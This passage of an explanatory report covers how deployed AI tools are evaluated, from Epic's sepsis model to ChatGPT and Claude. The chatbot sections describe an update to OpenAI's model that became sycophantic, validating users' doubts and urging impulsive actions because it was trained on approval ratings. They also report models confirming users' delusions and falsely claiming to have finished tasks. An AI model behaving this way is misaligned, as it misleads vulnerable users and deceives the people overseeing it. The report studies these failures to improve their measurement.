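| Only before doctors began to act as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the tool ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Its positive predictive value matches the 4.9% of stays in which sepsis occurred, so an alert at that stage gave the doctor no information about whether a patient had a higher risk of sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the first row partly because its inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise after a doctor had recognised the illness. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably reflect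 clinicians' suspicion.

The middle row, which uses the conventional cut-off, leaves out most of this problem. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of the orders that suggest doctors suspected it came before the patient met the formal criteria. The orders are only a rough sign of suspicion, since doctors also give fluids and test lactate for other reasons, but they come much closer than the formal criteria to the moment when doctors no longer learn anything from an alert.

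### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of statistical model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model locally. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. Version 2 still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before doctors began to act, so it seems to provide information that doctors don't yet have.

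Most of the tool's alerts are still false. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one that works in one hospital can fail in another. The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught there to about 42%.

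Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research (Sepsis-3), and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across these definitions. The paper's discussion describes no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, which is true of scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

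The result also depends on whether researchers evaluate the tool once per hospital stay or repeatedly during it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins and ignores any earlier false alarms in the same patient. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. When the team instead checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

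The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses deal with alerts one at a time. It probably understates how well a locally tuned version can perform, because Tufts used the untuned one. Wong and colleagues studied four systems and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored each prediction separately over twelve hours. Even in those systems, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in that period.

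Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the alert load. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting the tool for eight hours after each alert, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silence the later, correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the tool together with its muting rule, because the rule changes which alerts staff see.

### When a correct alert looks like a false alarm

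Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital, and 100 of them will develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, which prevents sepsis in half of the 80. Sixty patients still develop sepsis: 40 the tool flagged and 20 it missed.

An analyst who later compares alerts with diagnoses will count 40 correct alerts out of 200. The analyst cannot distinguish the 40 alerts that prevented sepsis from false alarms, because in both cases the patient had an alert and no sepsis. The table shows how the tool's measured accuracy would change if it prevented more or fewer cases.

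| Share of flagged cases that treatment prevents | Sepsis cases recorded | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 60 | 20% | 67% |
| Three quarters | 40 | 10% | 50% |
| All | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found large errors of this kind in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a tool that was saving lives.

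The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis, avoids this problem. In the example, it is 97.5% however well the treatment works, because 780 of the 800 unflagged patients stay free of sepsis in every case. Ansari and colleagues prove that treatment doesn't change this statistic as long as the tool influences doctors only through its alerts. But the statistic is nearly useless for a rare condition. Version 2 scored 97% to 99% on it at the four health systems, where sepsis was so uncommon that flagging patients at random would have scored about 94% to 98%.

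The feedback can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organs are failing. An alert may prompt those orders for a patient who is ill for some other reason, and the patient is then recorded as a sepsis case that the tool appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after version 2 replaced version 1, which is somewhat reassuring. But version 1 had already been sending alerts, and extra recorded cases could cancel out prevented ones, so a steady rate does not rule out that alerts had both effects.

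### Ways to separate accuracy from effect

Running the tool silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, gives the cleanest measure of its accuracy. The software stores its scores without showing them to anyone, so they cannot affect treatment, but no patient benefits from the tool during the test. At Mass General Brigham the test lasted five and a half months, and 5,832 encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition. A silent test also cannot measure whether alerts improve care, and it has to happen before the hospital relies on the tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on them.

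After launch, a hospital can withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and compare the tool's scores with outcomes in that group. This gives an unbiased estimate of the tool's accuracy, and comparing the group with everyone else gives an unbiased estimate of its effect on health. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts may put patients at risk once the alerts have become part of standard care. In the example above, a hospital that withholds alerts from a tenth of its patients must admit 10,000 people to observe 100 untreated cases in that group, and alerts would have prevented 40 of those cases. Withholding alerts does no harm if they don't help patients, but the hospital can't know this beforehand.

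A staggered introduction avoids taking alerts away from anyone. Wards or hospitals switch the tool on on different dates, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the baseline. Both groups go through the same flu season and the same changes in medical practice, so the comparison is fairer than a before-and-after one. This design delays any benefit for the last wards in line, needs enough wards to average out their differences, and can be used only once. It also measures the combined effect of the tool, staff and treatment, so if deaths don't fall, the alerts may be wrong or doctors may be ignoring them.

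The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues began using version 2 at different times between August 2023 and November 2024, but the study was not designed to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that suggests better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after one provider introduced alerts. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the later group, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

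Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that requires no withheld alerts. They first estimate how much the tool has changed the overall rate of the illness, using the number of patients treated before and after launch and the effect of treatment on those patients. The corrected positive predictive value is then

corrected value = observed value − (change in the illness rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

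In the example where treatment prevents half of the flagged cases, the tool flags 20% of patients and the sepsis rate falls by 4 percentage points, from 10% to 6%. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40, which is the true value.

It works this simply because the example supplies the change in the rate. In a real hospital, the analyst must estimate the effect of treatment from patients whom doctors chose to treat, and assume she has measured everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which no data can confirm. The method has so far worked in simulations. It handles only tools that make one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

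### Drift with late and missing diagnoses

Hospitals also need to know whether a tool that worked at launch still works. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for every week of their silent test and detected no drift, but a silent test can't reveal changes that the alerts cause. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals usually check their tools manually and only occasionally, so patients may suffer significant harm before anyone notices a decline in performance.

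Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the patients change but the link between their data and the illness stays the same, for instance when a hospital starts to serve an older population. In label shift, the illness becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the link itself changes, which can happen when new medical guidelines alter how doctors care for patients with given symptoms.

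Dolin and colleagues propose checking for these changes with formal statistical tests. One test compares patient data from before and after launch. If they differ by more than chance would explain, a further test checks whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance. Covariate shift, a change in the patient mix, is easier to detect because the test needs only the tool's inputs, which a hospital has at once. But the patient mix and the tool's accuracy can each change without the other. To detect concept drift or a drop in performance, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, which the paper describes as often late, costly or unavailable.

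How long a hospital takes to detect a fall in the tool's sensitivity depends on its number of sepsis cases. It needs about 150 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, with a 5% risk of reporting a fall when there was none. MetroHealth, a large hospital in Cleveland and one of the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, recorded about 34 cases a week, so it would need about a month. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would need most of a year. Checking older patients or a single ward separately would take longer still. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the most informative patients for doctors to review, though they list the shortage of diagnoses among the unsolved problems.

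More diagnoses don't help if they come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before that point, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. All eight accounts were of sepsis, which may have made the clinicians quicker to treat than they would be on a busy ward. Even so, a warning that comes before a patient meets the definition can still come after treatment should have started.

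Some patients with sepsis are never diagnosed. Sepsis-3 requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient who never receives them does not count as a case. If the tool misses that patient too, the hospital records no error by the tool or the staff. A warning would have mattered most for these patients, but no test that relies on such a definition can show how many there are.

The feedback problem also affects the statistical tests for drift. If alerts begin to prevent half of the flagged cases, the positive predictive value in the example drops from 40% to 20%, and a correctly designed test will indicate that the tool has deteriorated. Before retraining the model, a hospital has to rule out that prevented cases caused the drop, for example by checking whether doctors now treat more of the flagged patients.

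### Who is supposed to keep watch

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. Dolin and colleagues write that the agency's guidelines stress continued evaluation after release, including monitoring of real-world performance, but they report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for such surveillance.

Dolin and colleagues take that figure from an earlier review. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of software for heart imaging, repeats it and credits it to Dolin and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm it. The figure also counts only plans, so the share of tools under effective surveillance could be higher or lower than 9%.

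The FDA also receives reports of problems with devices, but someone must first connect a patient's harm to the software. That is unlikely when the tool gives no warning and the doctors also miss the sepsis. Recalls have the same limitation if they depend on somebody noticing a fault. In the independent studies of Epic's model, researchers compared every score with what happened to the patient, whether or not anyone had reported a problem.

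Such comparisons need data that no single party holds. Epic designs the model, while each hospital sets its own threshold and keeps its own patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems analysed their patients separately and pooled only the results. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google, predicts the same difficulty with generative AI in medicine. It proposes that developers track drift while hospitals watch for harm in daily use, and warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

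EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. In the United States, the FDA asked for public comment in 2025 on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use. A requirement to report positive predictive value alone would penalise a company whose alerts lead to effective treatment. So companies would also need to report how often doctors acted on the alerts, and include results from a silent or randomised comparison where a hospital can run one.

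## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy update and the counting of users in distress

A company that runs a chatbot sees what people type but rarely learns how they fared afterwards, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually which of its patients had sepsis. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please, and it has published an account of the update. Six months after the withdrawal, it published an estimate of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Neither publication counts people whom ChatGPT harmed, and such a count would be hard to produce even for a company that can search every conversation.

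### Withdrawn after four days

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

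OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to soften the effect. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

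The company's initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said mainly that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin". He likened the longer account, published on May 2, to a good postmortem of a computer outage. It sets out the evidence that OpenAI had before the release:

| Evidence | What it indicated |
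|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide; no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

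OpenAI launched the update because its numbers were favourable and users in a trial liked it, despite the misgivings of a few testers. It now describes that decision as wrong. It has since promised to block a launch over personality or behaviour problems even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression.

That promise is sensible, though hard to judge from one episode. Testers may also find a model slightly off when an update turns out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often their past warnings were right. Its account also gives no figures for how much better users liked the new version or how the feedback had changed by Sunday. The three days between the end of the rollout and the start of the withdrawal show how long it took to detect a change in the model's behaviour, which anyone could see in its replies. Harm to users who acted on those replies could have taken much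 longer to appear, and nobody has published a count of it.

### Why approval can rise as safety falls

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

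A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading a reply. A man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him may be glad to have his suspicion confirmed, and give the reply a thumbs-up before he has confronted anyone. He will have no reason to regret that rating if he never discovers that he was wrong. Approval therefore measures safety only to the extent that users can recognise a harmful reply when they read it.

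A trial is less informative when it uses the same measure as the training. A model trained to win thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, whatever else it has learned. A good result then confirms that the training worked, but provides little independent evidence that the model is good for people.

Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 conversations earn a thumbs-up with the old model. The new model pleases ten more users but seriously misleads one. Even if that user notices and gives a thumbs-down, approval rises from 80% to about 81%. The company would need a separate measure to notice the harm, and OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not include one.

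### How many users show signs of distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three groups of users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had written detailed definitions of worrying conversations, which outside clinicians reviewed, and searched production traffic for matches. To convert OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, the table uses the figure of 800 million weekly users from TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

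| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers of people in them cannot be added together. The definitions also differ between columns. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It warns that all these figures may change materially as its methods improve.

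Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies to users in serious difficulty. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but it is modest, because two people who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how well clinicians agree on which users are in distress, and the estimates in the table depend on that judgement.

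### Distress is not harm

People in a crisis seek help in many places, including ChatGPT, so a count of such conversations would be above zero even if the chatbot helped everyone who used it. The figures show how many people may be at risk from a bad reply, which makes them closer to a measure of exposure than of outcomes.

The quality of ChatGPT's replies is a closer measure of harm than the number of users in distress. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it does not say how common such replies were before the update. If 10% of replies to suicidal users had been inadequate, the update would have lowered the share to 3.5%. Assuming each user received one reply a week, about 42,000 users a week would still receive an inadequate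 one. If the original share was 1%, the number would be about 4,200.

Test scores do not show how often ChatGPT responds badly to users in distress in actual use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on a new mental health test rose from 27% for the older model to 93% for the newer one. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

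To show that ChatGPT causes or prevents distress, researchers would have to compare groups of people who differ only in the chatbot they use. OpenAI can already do this with a trial like the one it ran before the April release, which assigns users to an old or a new version. Such a trial could track signs of distress along with thumbs-up ratings. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a trial with about 1.1 million users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The two groups together would make up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's users. It would be unethical to give people a version known to be worse, but a company could introduce an improvement in stages and compare users who have it with those still waiting, as hospitals can with a sepsis tool.

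Even a randomised trial could mislead if it measured distress only by what people type. A warmer model may prompt more users to disclose suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the recorded rate even if their health stayed the same or improved. Researchers would need information from outside the chat, such as surveys or medical records. They would also need far more people to measure deaths. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, detecting a 10% rise would require following about 16 million people in each group for a year.

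### When most flags are wrong

OpenAI's estimates also depend on a labelling system that must find very rare conversations, a long-standing problem in medical screening. The estimates are affected by both the system's sensitivity (its recall) and its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose that 0.05% of conversations show signs of suicidal intent, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 450 of the 500 true cases. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,500, or about 1,000, so only 31% of its roughly 1,450 flags would be correct. A company that reported the share of flagged conversations would announce 0.145%, almost three times the true figure.

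Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this. The share flagged is the sum of the correct and the false flags:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.05%, as it should be.

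The correction works only if the company knows the grader's specificity almost exactly. Suppose the true specificity is 99.95%, but the analyst assumes 99.9%. The grader flags about 450 true cases and 500 harmless conversations, or 0.095% of the total, so the formula gives (0.00095 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, which is about −0.006%. A negative share of users in distress is impossible, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. If the true specificity is instead 99.85%, the same calculation gives 0.11%, which is about twice the true share but plausible enough that she might not notice the error.

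Distinguishing a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.95% takes roughly 20,000 harmless, human-checked conversations, of which the grader would falsely flag about 20 at the lower specificity and 10 at the higher. The checkers must also be wrong less than once in a thousand times, which seems optimistic given how often clinicians disagreed about the replies. OpenAI acknowledges the basic problem in a footnote, comparing it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but does not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity.

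It takes less work to estimate precision directly by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, because the company can then calculate prevalence without knowing the specificity. If precision is 31%, reading 1,000 flagged conversations would estimate it to within about three percentage points. Recall remains hard to measure, because in this example only one unflagged conversation in 20,000 is a missed case.

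False flags add up when a company counts users instead of conversations, because each message a user sends is another chance for one. If a grader checks messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, it will flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 harmless messages in a week. That is two thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reports for suicidal planning. A company can reduce this error by rechecking flagged users before counting them.

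### Studying conversations that nobody reads

All of these checks require someone to read conversations that users believed were private. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to reduce the need for such reading. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without revealing who searched for what.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how the system works. A language model, instructed to leave out personal details, reads each conversation and briefly describes some aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50. A model summarizes each remaining cluster, and another model scores the summary from 1 to 5 on how much it reveals about individuals. Analysts see only the summaries.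 The protection is imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* is a study of how to extract private information from such summaries.

Clio is good at finding patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it is less suited to measuring rare patterns, because analysts never see the conversations and so cannot check whether the model described them correctly.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, they measured the potential for disempowerment as a proxy.

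A small, cheap model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of these from none to severe. A severe case of reality distortion is one in which Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. For value judgements, a severe rating means that the user systematically hands moral decisions to Claude, and for actions, that he hands over many decisions in different parts of his life. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

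| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion.

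The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall without anyone being safer, so a company that wants to follow the trend should report each topic separately.

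The labelling problem affects this study too, though the initial filter reduces it. The table's severe rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the filter. All 1,140 could be false flags if the grader wrongly rated as severe 1% of the conversations that passed. Without the filter, an error rate of less than 0.1% would have been enough to produce that many. A separate test suggests that the filter also misses about 12% of moderate and severe cases.

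To check the grader, the team compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is good agreement for such subjective judgements, but even one-level errors can greatly distort the count of severe cases. The grader found moderate reality distortion about five times as often as severe, so if it rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

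The clusters show some of the grader's mistakes. It flagged 539 conversations because the user treated Claude as an authority, but in the second most common pattern among them, users did the reverse and demanded that Claude call them "Master". The definitions are also broad. One cluster rated moderate for action distortion consists of people who had Claude write complete news articles for social media. That may be a problem for readers, but it is weak evidence that the users had lost control of their lives.

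The team also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, the user regretted an action, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot. But the figures could also be too high. The team had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing this part of the grader, and if it wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, that would account for the whole 0.048%.

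The study examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those it flagged as having moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed regret over an action, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. We would expect this pattern if people can judge a reply's effects only once they can see them. It supports OpenAI's explanation of its April mistake with data from a different company.

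It is less clear whether training on such ratings always makes a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training in place of human raters, on up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 synthetic prompts that invited dependence. The replies it scored highest were about as disempowering as the average candidate, so its scores neither favored disempowering replies, as users apparently did, nor penalized them.

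In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic says it cannot explain the rise. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. As the models make fewer obvious mistakes, people may also send fewer complaints about code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. A random sample of all conversations would have avoided that last problem, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time.

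### Lawsuits and clinical trials

In a lawsuit, unlike in the company statistics, the person and the outcome are known. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively and that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, calls this response disturbing and says Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

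The logs can show whether ChatGPT's replies were bad, and a court can find a company at fault for them, but we can't tell from the logs what Adam Raine would have done without the chatbot. We also can't tell from the number of such cases how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. If one in 10,000 of its 800 million users died by suicide each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 80,000 deaths, and some of those people would have discussed their plans with it. Measuring ChatGPT's effect requires comparing how often its users die with how often similar people who don't use it die, and complaints about ChatGPT contain no data on non-users.

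Lawsuits are also slow to appear. Alice Carrier, 19, died in July 2025, and her mother's suit became public in June 2026, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* and Washenko's *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (2026). Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his parents sued in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody.

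By the time a case is filed, the product has often changed. After the early suits, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and in May 2026 it added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person when a user reports suicidal intentions. According to Babel, some of these features need the user's prior consent and work only for adults. When Austin Gordon's mother sued over his death in November 2025, OpenAI told CBS News that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people toward support (*ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). A verdict about the version he used would not show whether those improvements work.

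The number of suits has grown quickly. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Two days later the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including the Habib case. Harm may not have grown at the same pace. The eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints are closer to one accusation than to eight. Publicity also brings forward families who might not otherwise have connected a death with a chatbot.

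Clinical trials can supply the missing comparison group. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, one led by Hannah Rose Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau, that studied the psychological effects of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. These results help test the claim that chatbots support people, but they are not evidence that chatbots cause crises, and trials of ordinary size are too small to reveal much about crises either way. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 participants developed psychosis, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 2.4 million people among 800 million users.

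## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour checked against real use

OpenAI recognised ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 only after releasing the update that caused it. In June 2026 it published a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations before release. The method estimates how often the model will misbehave, and OpenAI can check the estimate once people are using it. Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

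The estimates forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT's replies, such as hateful content or invented search results, as a proxy for harm to users. Unlike a score on an ordinary safety test, these forecasts can be proved wrong by real use.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose GPT-5.2 is running in ChatGPT and OpenAI wants to replace it with GPT-5.4. The company takes a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2 and cuts off each conversation after the sampled message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. Graders label the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flag for each kind is the forecast. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

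OpenAI then freezes the forecasts and the graders' instructions. After the release, the same graders label GPT-5.4's replies to real users, and the team compares the observed rate of misbehaviour with the forecast rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

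The sample excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, OpenAI's own employees and ChatGPT Enterprise. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the coding agent Codex and from the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so the rates may not hold for those chats.

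Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning the team made them without knowing the outcomes. It made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect. The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, but later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were still blind, though not made entirely before the release.

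### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The team tested whether these adversarial prompts or the simulation better predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next release. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7.

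Extremist content accounts for part of that lead. The adversarial prompts drew no extremist replies from any of the models, so they wrongly predicted no change for each of the three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the adversarial prompts 9 times, both little better than chance.

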